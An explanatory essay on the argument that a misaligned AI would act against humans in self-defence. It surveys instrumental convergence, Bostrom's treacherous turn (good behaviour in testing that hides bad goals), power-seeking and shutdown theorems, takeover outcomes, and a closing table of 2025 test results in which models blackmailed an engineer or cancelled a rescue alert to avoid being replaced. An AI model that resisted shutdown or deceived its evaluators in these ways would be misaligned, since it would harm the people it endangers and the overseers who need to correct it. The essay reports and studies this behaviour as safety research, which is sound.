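# Would a Misaligned AI Treat Humans as a Threat? The Argument and Its Possible Outcomes, from Extinction to Indifference

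## What the argument says and which outcomes are in dispute

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. One argument for fearing such a system is that it would act in self-defence. People can switch an AI off, retrain it or build a rival to it, and any of these could keep it from reaching its goals. On this argument, a capable enough misaligned AI would therefore treat people as a threat, and would kill them or take power from them. Some researchers accept that misaligned AI may exist one day but expect it to bargain with people, keep out of their way, ignore them, or never become strong enough to matter. Writers on all sides also mean different things by disaster. Some mean the death of every human, while others also include a future in which everyone lives comfortably but humans make no important decisions.

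In 2023 a story about a military drone brought this argument to a wide audience. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference that May about a simulated drone ordered to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites. A human operator had to approve each strike. When the operator withheld permission, Hamilton said, the drone killed the operator for blocking its mission. The trainers then taught it that it would lose points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

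None of this happened. On 2 June an Air Force spokesperson said that the service had run no such test and called the episode a "hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation", according to Air Force Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023). Hamilton said he had misspoken. The thought experiment came from outside the military, but Full Fact, in *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023), could not establish where. Hamilton still called it "a plausible outcome", which is an officer's opinion rather than a test result. The story is worthless as evidence about drones, but it illustrates the argument rather well because it contains every step.

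### The six premises

1. The AI has goals that people did not intend.
2. People can interfere with the AI, and they would.
3. Their interference lowers the chance that the AI reaches its goals.
4. The AI understands this.
5. Acting against people is the best response available to it.
6. It is able to succeed.

If all six hold, the AI acts against people and wins, but it doesn't follow that it kills them. In the drone story, wrecking the tower ends the interference just as well as killing the operator does.

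"Goal" means less here than it does for a person. Holden Karnofsky's essay on the blog Cold Takes, *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, uses "aim" instead, meaning that a system makes choices and plans to bring about a particular state of the world. The chess computer Deep Blue aimed at checkmate in this sense because it picked moves that fitted into plans ending in checkmate, whether or not it wanted anything. The imaginary drone's aim was close to what its trainers wanted. They wanted it to destroy missile sites when the operator agreed, but they got a drone that aimed to destroy the sites and treated the need for agreement as an obstacle.

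How likely an AI is to have such aims is a separate question from what would follow if it had them. The philosopher Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, accuses the pessimists of confusing the two. He thinks the usual thought experiments support only the claim that people could do little if a vastly superior AI formed the goal of wiping out humanity, not the claim that progress in AI is likely to produce such a goal. He expects machines to gain the ability to plan and act in the world gradually, which would give people time to keep them friendly. The distinction is fair, but Agar applies it to an AI whose goal is human extinction, and the six premises don't require that goal. In them, harm to people is a means to some other goal, which could be as ordinary as winning at chess.

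The third premise, that interference hurts the AI's chances of achieving its goal, depends on the goal. For example, an AI whose only aim was to follow its operator's latest order would lose nothing if the operator ordered it to stop. Formal results on power-seeking are relevant mostly to this premise.

The argument depends more on the claim that acting against people is the AI's *best* response. The AI could instead hide, copy itself somewhere safer, offer a deal, or behave well and wait. Whether conflict is better than these options depends partly on the AI's chance of winning. As Shulman (2010) argued early on in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, an AI that might plausibly beat humanity, but could not be confident of it, is less likely to succeed in a conflict and so has less motive to start one when it could cooperate. An AI so strong that people can no longer hinder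 it has no defensive motive to attack them, though it may have other reasons to harm them. The self-defence argument is therefore strongest for an AI that is strong enough to win but that people could still stop if it waited.

Corporations are a useful test of the argument. The research group AI Impacts lays out a broader case for catastrophe in *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* (2024), and one objection it lists is that this case seems to apply to corporations too, which have not destroyed anyone's future. Of the six premises, the early ones often hold for a company. Its aims diverge from the public's, regulators can interfere, interference costs it money, and its managers know this. Yet companies lobby regulators, sue them or comply, because attacking them would be a terrible plan and would fail. Anyone who thinks AI would be different must explain why the last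 two premises hold for AI when they fail for a company. The usual explanation is that AI could be far more capable than its opponents and would not depend on human staff who might refuse.

AI Impacts calls its argument "suggestive but not watertight" and says that whether it succeeds depends on how many badly motivated systems there are, how far their goals differ from human ones, how much smarter they are, and how easily they could do damage. These systems also have to be compared with people who have AI tools of their own. The argument assumes that humanity builds AI at least as capable as any person at nearly everything, and that nobody makes a special effort to prevent the danger. Its conclusion describes what happens by default, so someone who expects serious precautions can accept the reasoning and still be fairly hopeful.

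### From the chess robot to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The modern form of the argument goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to share certain "drives", including protecting themselves from harm, guarding their goals against change, and acquiring resources. His running example is a chess robot, which can't win games if someone unplugs it. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a lecture on the paper, Omohundro (2009) described the robot resisting being switched off and taking resources with no built-in concern for whom it hurts.

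In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) considered what happens if the robot expects the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it. Blocking one attempt is then not enough, so the robot acquires the subgoal of stopping the roboticist permanently. Its utility function, the rule by which it scores possible futures, counts chess wins and subtracts nothing for murder. This is the clearest form of the self-defence argument, and it depends on the robot expecting the roboticist to persist. The essay also describes cases in which a system might give way. A system that faces destruction in war may accept changes to its goals in order to keep some of them, and one that has become very poor may accept payment for such changes. Omohundro defined a drive as a tendency that a system acts on unless something explicitly contradicts it. He recommended building cooperative goals into systems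 and using laws to restrain those that lack them.

In *Superintelligence* (2014) the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned these ideas into a case about the fate of humanity. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across very many fields. John Danaher, on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), reconstructs the book's central argument from three theses:

- the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else;
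- almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal;
- most final goals give a superintelligence reason to gather resources without limit.

Bostrom then adds that human bodies consist of useful atoms and that people depend on many other nearby resources. So the first superintelligence could have the power and the reason to act in ways that cause human extinction.

That chain of reasoning doesn't involve a threat from anyone. Bostrom also saw people as a possible danger to the AI, but he was more certain that they were resources. In a sentence that Agar quotes, he writes, "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." A critic who showed that a superintelligence would have nothing to fear from people would answer Omohundro's chess robot example but leave most of Bostrom's argument unanswered.

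Bostrom also argued that developers could not rule out bad goals by testing an AI before releasing it. An AI with bad goals and enough understanding would behave well during testing in order to be released, and would show its goals only once opposition could no longer stop it. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. It extends the premise that the AI understands human interference, since a system that understands interference can avoid provoking it. A drawback of the argument, as Danaher points out in a blog post, is that if safe and treacherous AIs would both behave well, no amount of good behaviour could ever rule out treachery, and some existing system might already be hiding its intentions. Danaher suspects that Bostrom, if pressed, would accept that a long record of harmless behaviour makes treachery much less likely, but finds no such qualification in the chapter.

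The best-known recent version of the argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose title states its thesis. It is by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. Developers grow AI systems by adjusting billions of numbers until the outputs look right, without understanding what drives the result. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that the systems' drives will diverge from what training rewarded, much as people evolved to seek energy-rich food and then invented sweeteners with no energy in them. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) presents the same position to policymakers and gives human extinction as the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like current methods.

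Self-defence plays a smaller part in this version. Soares said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that when AIs do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect." *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, finds it vivid but unproven because it does not settle how hard it is to give an AI the intended goals, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, or how the world will have changed before anyone builds one. Those doubts mainly concern the first and last of the six premises, and they apply whether the AI kills people as a precaution or as a side effect.

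### Threats, material and bystanders

The history mixes together three ways in which a person can matter to a misaligned AI. None of them involves hatred.

A person is a threat when they are able and likely to lower the chance that the AI reaches its goal. The roboticist with a hand on the plug is one example. In *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, Bostrom described to the journalist Kathleen Miles an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paper clips. Anyone who might switch it off is also a threat, because there would then be fewer clips, so the AI would prefer a world without people. Miles asked whether a modest goal would help, such as a hundred clips a day for ten days. Bostrom thought it would not, because the AI would still want to be as sure as possible of hitting the target, and people could still shut it off before it did.

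A person is material when the AI can use their body or belongings. The paper-clip AI also has this reason, since human bodies contain atoms it could turn into clips. Miles quotes a less fanciful example from Bostrom's book. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915, before tractors and cars replaced them. The owners had no grudge against the horses and nothing to fear from them, but they sold many to meatpackers, who turned them into dog food, bone meal, leather and glue. By the early 1950s, two million horses were left.

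An AI may harm bystanders while pursuing its goal, even though they don't endanger that goal. Yudkowsky and Soares use orangutans as an example, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Most people would like orangutans to thrive, but people destroy their forests anyway because they want the land.

The same person can be all three at once, and the boundaries are not always sharp. Agar suggests that a superintelligence might regard people as a householder regards ants in the kitchen. The ants are hardly a threat, but the householder kills them because they get in the way of a clean worktop. People can also be useful to an AI as workers or trading partners, which gives it a reason to keep them alive for as long as they remain useful.

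The roles matter because different things would keep people safe in each. If the AI sees people as a threat, they could in principle survive by becoming harmless to it, which would happen if it disarmed them, made a reliable deal with them or moved out of their reach. Being harmless would not protect people the AI wanted to use as material. Bystanders would be safe if the AI's projects stayed small or happened elsewhere, or if the AI cared enough about people to avoid harming them. The roles should also change in importance as an AI grows stronger, because people become less of a threat to it while its projects become larger and harder to avoid. A superintelligence that did not fear humanity could therefore still endanger it.

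### The outcomes

An AI takeover happens when misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over what happens on Earth, against human wishes. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, excludes cases where people hand over power in trades and the AIs largely keep their side. It also excludes cases where digital descendants of humans, such as emulated minds, hold an appreciable share of the power. The term describes who is in control and leaves open what happens to people afterwards.

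| Outcome | What happens | Who ends up in control |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Every human being dies | AI systems, if any survive |
| Mass death | A large share of humanity dies and the rest survive | AI systems or people |
| Disempowerment | People survive but permanently lose control over their future | AI systems |
| Coexistence | People and misaligned AI each keep real power, because they cooperate or because they avoid each other | Both |
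| Being ignored | The AI pursues its goals without attacking people, protecting them or dealing with them | AI systems, over whatever they want |
| Failed takeover | Misaligned AI tries to seize power and loses | People |
| No takeover | Misaligned AI never gains effectively all power | People, alone or alongside AI |

Several of these outcomes can occur together. Coexistence and a failed takeover both count as "no takeover". Mass death can accompany a successful takeover or a failed one, so the absence of a takeover does not guarantee safety. For example, an AI could release a pandemic that kills much of humanity and still lose the war, leaving the survivors in control. Redwood Research warns in its notes that failed attempts could kill many people even if none succeeds.

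An AI that avoids people can look like one that ignores them, but it changes its plans to stay clear of them, perhaps because a fight would set it back. An AI that ignores people doesn't adjust its plans, so they are safe only where those plans happen not to affect them. Being ignored also differs from indifference, which is the attitude of giving human welfare no weight for or against. An indifferent AI may kill everyone as a side effect of what it builds.

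### Hard cases

Redwood Research's notes describe an AI with a slight preference for sparing humanity that boils the oceans and destroys the biosphere but keeps some people alive in a shelter. This outcome is disempowerment rather than extinction. If the shelter holds ten thousand people out of eight billion, it is also mass death.

A less restrictive reserve is harder to classify. Suppose the AI leaves the whole Earth to humans, who hold elections and run their own hospitals, and forbids them only to leave the planet or build powerful computers. Whether this is coexistence or disempowerment depends on whether people could change the terms, or at least make the AI worse off for breaking them. If they could do neither, they keep their freedoms only as long as the AI allows it, so the definition counts them as disempowered, even if life there is pleasant and they call it coexistence.

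Next, suppose the AI scans everyone's brain, runs the copies on computers and discards the bodies, without asking. Philosophers have long disputed whether a copy is the same person, and Redwood Research avoids the question by relying on the person's own view. It counts copying as death unless the person consents or would be fine with it on reflection, taking into account what happens to them afterwards. An AI cannot get around this by editing the copies until they are content, because Redwood Research also counts as death any change, made without informed consent, that turns someone into an extremely different person. Its example is rewiring everybody's brain to approve of the AI.

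This rule seems sensible for individuals, but it has an odd result for the species. The same scanner could kill one person and spare another, depending on whether each would be at peace with life as a copy. Since extinction requires every human to die, one person who would be at peace with it is enough to prevent extinction. Knowing that humanity had avoided extinction would then tell us very little about what happened to the other eight billion people.

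Finally, the AI might kill everyone and later create beings that resemble humans. Redwood Research counts this as extinction, however many such beings there are, if they do not descend in any real sense from people now alive. In the notes, it counts a death towards extinction only if the takeover causes it, with a limit of 300 years, and it excludes people who knowingly choose to die out or to turn themselves into something very unlike a human. Resemblance to humans should not be reassuring on its own. For example, a reader commenting under the post imagines an AI with some distorted remnant of its training that fills its computers with crude simulated humans who praise its work around the clock.

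### Catastrophes in which nobody dies

Much of the literature uses the terms "existential catastrophe" and "existential risk", which cover more than human extinction. Bostrom (2009) defined an existential disaster as an event that wipes out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently prevents most of what such life could have become. The definition in *Superintelligence*, which Danaher's blog quotes, has the same two parts. The second part can be met without anyone dying. If an AI seized control, kept every living person healthy, and used the rest of the reachable universe for paper clips, humanity would have lost nearly all of what it might have become. Keeping humans in a reserve and treating them well would be an existential catastrophe for the same reason.

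Readers miss this easily. In a peer-reviewed article, Agar defines "existential catastrophe" as human extinction and argues against that narrower claim. AI Impacts avoids this confusion by using "extinction-level bad" for outcomes as bad as extinction, whether or not anyone dies. In one of its routes to such a future, AI systems don't attack people but end up with most of the money and influence because they are better at gaining them. Redwood Research likewise holds that a takeover that killed no one would still disempower humanity and probably make the long-run future much less good.

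In other respects the definition is narrow, and it excludes some terrible outcomes. A failed takeover that killed a billion people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors recovered and went on to flourish. Even human extinction might not count, because Bostrom's definition refers to Earth-originating intelligent life, which arguably includes AI. Whether it counted would then depend on whether the AI's future was a good one. Yudkowsky and Soares do not object to successors as such. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on their *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, they say that they value minds in general, including minds that run on transistors and have nothing like human values. But they predict that superintelligence built on the current path will kill everyone *and* destroy the future. Those are two predictions, so a probability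 given for one cannot be read as a probability of the other.

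## Why human interference could count against an AI's goal

An instrumental goal is something an agent wants only because it helps with another goal. Money is an instrumental goal for most people, as staying plugged in is for Omohundro's chess robot. Together, the first four premises of the self-defence argument amount to the claim that a misaligned AI would have an instrumental goal of keeping people from interfering with it.

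People can clearly interfere with today's AI systems. Developers routinely retrain and replace them, and would surely do so to one they caught misbehaving. AI systems also develop unintended goals, at least in simple cases. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives several examples despite doubting the wider argument. One agent was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, came to value the keys themselves, and in a place full of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad also points out that an AI that valued green-tea drinking slightly too much would count as misaligned. The first premise covers that AI as well as one whose goals clash badly with human control, and much of the dispute depends on which kind developers are likely to build.

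Whether an AI understands that people might stop it depends on the system. The game-playing program MuZero almost certainly doesn't know that anyone could shut it down, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want, as Thornley (2024) observes in *The shutdown problem*. An agent that browses the web and writes code can find out that people could shut it down, and in some experiments current models have worked around a shutdown they knew was coming. The third premise is that interference lowers the AI's chance of reaching its goal.

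### When resisting pays

Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of reaching its goal if people leave it alone, but there is a 30% chance that people stop it first. Its overall chance of success is then 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%, which is 27 percentage points lower than it would be without interference. If the AI cared only about this goal and could remove the interference without risk or using resources, it would do so.

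Resistance usually carries a risk, though. Let *d* be the chance that people detect it, and suppose they shut the AI down for good if they detect it and never stop the AI if they don't. Resisting then succeeds with probability 0.9 × (1 − *d*), which is higher than 0.63 only if *d* is below 0.3. The 0.9 cancels out, so the AI gains from resisting only if people are less likely to detect the resistance than to stop an AI that doesn't resist.

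Small changes to the story move the break-even point a long way:

| Change to the example | Resisting pays while the chance of detection is below |
|---|---|
| No change | 30% |
| Resisting uses up effort, so success without interference falls from 0.9 to 0.85 | 26% |
| Undetected resistance cuts the chance of a stop only to 10% | 22% |
| Punishment is worse than failure (−0.5, where failure is 0 and success is 1) | 19% |
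| If people stop a cooperative AI, a successor takes up its goal and succeeds with probability 0.45 | 15% |

The punishment in the fourth row could be retraining that makes the AI work against its old goal. The last row matters because an AI can want something done without caring who does it. If its successor would do it just as well, stopping the AI would not set back its goal.

Sienicki and Sienicki give the general form of this comparison in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026). They compare the chance of success under two plans from the same starting point, taking the downsides of both into account. They also warn against inferring the incentive from a track record. Even if systems that stayed on succeeded more often, staying on might not be the cause, since people may have switched off the ones that were failing.

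An AI also has more reason to resist interference when its task takes longer. If the chance that people step in is 1% each day, the chance that they do so within five weeks is about 30%, as in the example. For a one-day task the chance is only 1%, so even a 2% risk of detection makes resistance not worthwhile. For a year-long task it is about 97%, so almost any risk of detection is worth taking.

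### Why most goals might favour staying on

That calculation starts from a particular goal, but Omohundro claimed that AIs with a wide range of goals would share certain drives, an idea Bostrom developed as instrumental convergence. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of this claim into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

The model is a standard one called a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves step by step among a finite number of states, each with a reward. The agent follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave.

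Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, and the states have rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the agent cares about its long-run average reward, it will settle in the state worth 3. There are 24 ways to assign the four rewards, and shutdown gets the 3 in only six of them. With a thousand other states to settle in, shutdown would get the top reward in one case out of 1,001. The theorems rest on similar rearrangements of rewards. If a reward function favours shutdown, swapping the rewards of shutdown and another final state gives one that favours staying on. Turner and colleagues applied this to Pac-Man with its usual scoring removed. A player caught by a ghost stays on one "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of other endings, so for most reward functions the optimal player avoids immediate death.

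The paper also defines power. Roughly, the power of a state is how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for already being there, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. An agent with more options generally has more power. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has power 1/2, while an agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two random draws.

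These results concern optimal agents in finite worlds with the right kind of symmetry. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that trained systems are rarely optimal and that designers usually try to choose a good reward function. They conjectured that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense, but said they did not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result beyond optimal agents to many other ways of making decisions. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies it to trained systems "insofar as" they optimise the reward they were trained on. This is a large qualification because a system trained with rewards may not try to maximise them once it is in use.

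Thorstad objects to the argument's reliance on counting states. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent can only count sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so engineers could easily make AI safe by adding enough of these states. A more natural reply is that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same. But then we can't infer much from the number of states, and the argument that agents would avoid shutdown relied on that number too.

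In a later theorem, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár try to account for training. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have performed optimally in training, and show that in some new situations most of these functions favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad (2026) replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that learning doesn't work like this. Someone who has learned not to steal doesn't have an even chance of stealing an unattended albino snake just because they have never seen one before. This seems right about the assumption of equal chances, but it doesn't show that what an AI learns about stealing or obedience will hold up in the unfamiliar situation of having real power, where training data is scarce.

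### What anyone can predict without knowing the goal

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow separates the claim that an AI would find power, technology or resources useful from the claim that it would be rational for the AI to pursue them. Bostrom conflated the two, but only the second predicts how the AI would behave. Being a billionaire would help most people with their projects, but few try to become one, because it would take a long time and they would probably fail.

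Gallow then tests that claim on an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are chosen at random from all possible desires. In any one-off choice between two acts, Sia is exactly as likely to favour one as the other. Gallow does find that when Sia has more options, or when its choices unfold over time, it leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards acts that give it more choices later. But Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or resources, and a disruptive agent might even leave more to chance by staying alive.

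Sia and Turner's agents behave differently partly because Sia can care about anything, including the choices it makes to reach an outcome. If Sia wants to calculate digits of pi, it may also dislike interrupting that work to turn humanity into computers. In Turner's model, a state has the same reward however the agent reached it. Neither model closely resembles a real system. Training often rewards results, which supports Turner's simplification, but developers also train systems to reach results in acceptable ways.

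Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed, which matters because people may retrain an AI instead of switching it off. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an AI could accept retraining without being irrational, though it might still resist.

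In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends what he calls a grain of truth in the older claim. He considers agents that care only about final outcomes, and he measures an agent's power by the range of gambles over outcomes it can bring about. A destroyed agent has only one gamble left, which is whatever happens without it. A surviving agent can usually get that same gamble by doing nothing, and it has others to choose from. So if survival requires no sacrifice, it is never worse for such an agent and is nearly always better. Where survival is strictly better, the agent will also accept a small enough risk to secure it.

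The size of the risk depends on the AI's goal, which makes prediction harder. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule one out, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise the chance of one to 1/4, leaving the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster rules out the disaster and is certain to be satisfied. An agent that wants only one of the ten raises the chance of that outcome, because 1/4 is better than the 1/9 it would get by ruling out another. Neither option gives more power regardless of the goal. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose.

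The problem largely goes away for an AI with a good chance at absolute or near-absolute power, because agents with almost any goal would want the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Tarsney expects the theory to be much less informative about AIs in a crowded world like the present one, where even the strongest actors can't hope for anything close to total control. One agent's power also doesn't always reduce another's. If several friends ordering a pizza would each go along with any suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way, which is roughly the situation of a misaligned AI and the people trying to correct it.

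### Can an AI be glad of an off-switch?

Some goals give an AI a reason to leave the off-switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, models a robot that wants what a particular human wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the robot is considering an action that would be worth +10 to the human if she likes it and −10 if she doesn't, and it estimates a 60% chance that she will like it. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits, she will allow the action if it is good for her and stop it if it is bad, which is worth 6 on average. The robot does best by waiting because her decision shows whether the action is good for her.

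This depends on her judgement being good enough. If she makes the wrong call 20% of the time, waiting is worth 4, which is still better than acting. At 40%, waiting is no better than acting. A robot that is 95% sure of the action has much less to learn from her, so it should stop waiting if she errs more than 5% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes how a robot that is too certain has little reason to defer to a human it knows to be irrational, while one that is too uncertain defers so much that it is not useful.

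To have this reason to defer, the robot also has to want what the human wants. When someone reaches for the off switch, an AI that wants paper clips learns only that there will soon be fewer of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed how developers could build an AI for which the third premise fails, but an AI with some other goal would not have this reason to defer.

Ideally, an agent would shut down when people press a button, would not try to prevent or cause the button press, and would otherwise do its job well. Thornley proved three theorems about why it is difficult for agents in general to combine these behaviors.

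The First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone or make a press more or less likely. Suppose the agent thinks at least one step ahead, has consistent preferences, wants better odds of getting what it prefers, and has no objection to tampering with the button as such. It will then try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome in which nobody presses the button, and try to cause one if it prefers the outcome in which somebody does.

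The Second Theorem shows that it is hard for an agent to be indifferent to when it shuts down. Take an agent that discovers facts and prefers finding more to finding fewer. It might have a short run or a long one and find from zero to five facts in either, which gives 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run. If the agent can always rank two options or call them exactly equal, it can be indifferent between the runs in at most six of those pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other, so it cares when it shuts down.

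The Third Theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to keep the shutdown button unpressed. Suppose the agent would rather find five facts today and five tomorrow than six today and two tomorrow, and would rather find six and two than find six today and then shut down. Then it prefers five and five to six and a shutdown, so it would give up a fact today to keep the button unpressed tomorrow. Developers want patient agents, because an agent that thinks only about its next step is of little use.

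These theorems don't specifically predict that an agent will resist shutdown, since an agent that prefers shutdown will try to bring it about. Thorstad also objects that they ignore how a request to shut down can change what an agent prefers. His dog likes to eat disgusting things off the pavement, but prefers to drop them when told to. An AI might likewise prefer to carry on, but prefer to stop once someone asks. The request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and an agent that cares about human wishes will not regard obeying and disobeying as equally good.

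Thornley considers training agents to dislike tampering with the button, but doubts that developers could be confident that the dislike was general and strong enough. Thorstad replies that this training is necessary only if the AI is already inclined to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the first premise. If "misaligned" means wrong in some respect, Thorstad's deferential AI counts as misaligned. But the self-defence argument requires an AI whose respect for human wishes is too weak to outweigh its other goals when the two conflict. That is a narrower class of system, and the theorems don't show how likely developers are to build one.

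Leaving gaps in an AI's preferences may also keep it from resisting shutdown. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button gave them extra time. The agents learned to choose at random between shorter and longer runs and to collect as many coins as they could in either. An agent with no preference about how long it runs has no reason to fight a shutdown, but Thorstad points out that it also misses coins it could have collected by always choosing the longer run. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. If designs like these make an AI noticeably less useful, some developers will be tempted to leave them out.

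### Short, limited and deferential goals

Many ordinary goals would give an AI little reason to resist human interference. Gallow imagines an AI, Sia, whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing new technology would delay the milk. A short errand also leaves people little time to interfere, so the AI has little to gain by guarding against them.

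Limiting the scope of an AI's goal is less clearly helpful. Bostrom is right that an AI with a modest paper-clip target would still gain by making success more certain, but the gain may be tiny. An AI that is already 99.9% sure of success can gain at most a tenth of a percentage point by resisting, so a 0.2% risk of detection is enough to deter it. This protects people only while they can detect and punish resistance, because an AI that could resist without risk might do so even for that small gain.

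An AI's goal might include deference to people. Sienicki and Sienicki state that resistance could be the better plan for an AI with a fixed objective that does not adequately allow for authorised changes or shutdown. With a different objective, or different constraints on what the AI can do, cooperation could be better. The AI may also have no reason to keep running because its task is finished or another system can take over. Even if resistance is the better plan in an idealised model, the trained system must still act on that incentive and have some way to affect the shutdown. If it is wrong about its situation, resistance could make its goal harder to achieve.

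One reply is that developers are unlikely to stop at short errands like fetching milk. They want agents that can run long projects, and training for long tasks may favour goals that persist through setbacks and interruptions. A long project gives people more time to step in, and a patient agent is more willing to give up some progress now to protect itself against interference later. This is a serious reply, but an agent can pursue a long-term goal without resisting being stopped. A builder can plan a year ahead and still stop work when the client cancels. Training could teach an AI to persist through obstacles while treating the client's decision as final, though whether it will do so reliably is an empirical question.

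A second reply is that even if most systems are harmless, one exception might be enough. If developers build 100 systems independently, and each has a 1% chance of a goal that favours resistance, the chance of at least one such system is about 63%. Tarsney similarly argues that even a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be plenty to worry about. Thornley adds that a method for making agents shut down safely may not help much if it makes them less useful, because some developers could choose more useful agents without it. So even if most goals are safe, that alone is not enough to be reassuring. But real systems are not independent, since many are copies of the same model or come from similar training. The exception would also have to be capable of serious harm despite opposition from people and the other 99 systems.

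### A reason to resist

If all four premises hold and the AI's goal gives too little weight to human control, the AI has a reason to make people less likely to stop it. In the original example, doing so could raise its chance of success by up to 27 percentage points, minus any losses from resisting. The AI could resist peacefully, for example by finishing early or persuading the operator not to stop it. Killing the operator might also work, but it has drawbacks and risks, and the four premises don't show that it is better than the alternatives.

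An agent can also value power without being willing to do anything to get it. Thorstad would find money useful for many purposes but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things as well. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly note that states seek power without always obliterating their rivals, perhaps because states give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. An AI with no such concern would lack that restraint, but it would still have to compare killing people with other ways of keeping them from stopping it. The premises so far give it a reason to resist interference, but they don't yet give it a reason to kill.

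## How current AI models behave when people stand in their way

Researchers can test parts of the self-defence argument on current AI systems. They give a model a job, interrupt it or threaten to replace it, and record what it does. Most of these tests use agents, which are models that can take actions such as running commands or sending emails.

A model that resists interruption might be trying to finish its task. It might value its own continuation, in which case it would resist even with no work left to do. Or it might treat a person as an enemy and act against them instead of just working around the interruption. These explanations can overlap, since a model could threaten an engineer to finish its task or to survive.

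The self-defence argument can apply to an AI that only wants to finish a task. Omohundro's chess robot resists being unplugged only because it wants to win games. But this resistance should be the easiest kind to remove, because it should stop once people cancel the task or make clear that stopping matters more than finishing. It would be harder to persuade a model that valued its own existence to accept being shut down.

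### Blackmail and a cancelled rescue

The best-known experiment is a 2025 study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It placed sixteen models, some from other developers, in simulated companies with fictional staff. In the main version, the model had the goal of serving American interests. It then learned that the company was moving away from that goal and planned to replace the model, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The model could threaten to expose the affair unless the engineer dropped the plan. Sluijs, who tabulated the published results, reports 100 runs for each model.

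In a second scenario, as the programmer Willison describes it, the executive in charge of shutting the model down is trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen. An automatic alert has gone to the emergency services, and the model can cancel it. The table combines the blackmail rates that Fortune (2025) reported with the rates for the server room scenario in Anthropic's chart.

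| Model | Blackmailed the engineer | Cancelled the emergency alert |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 94% |

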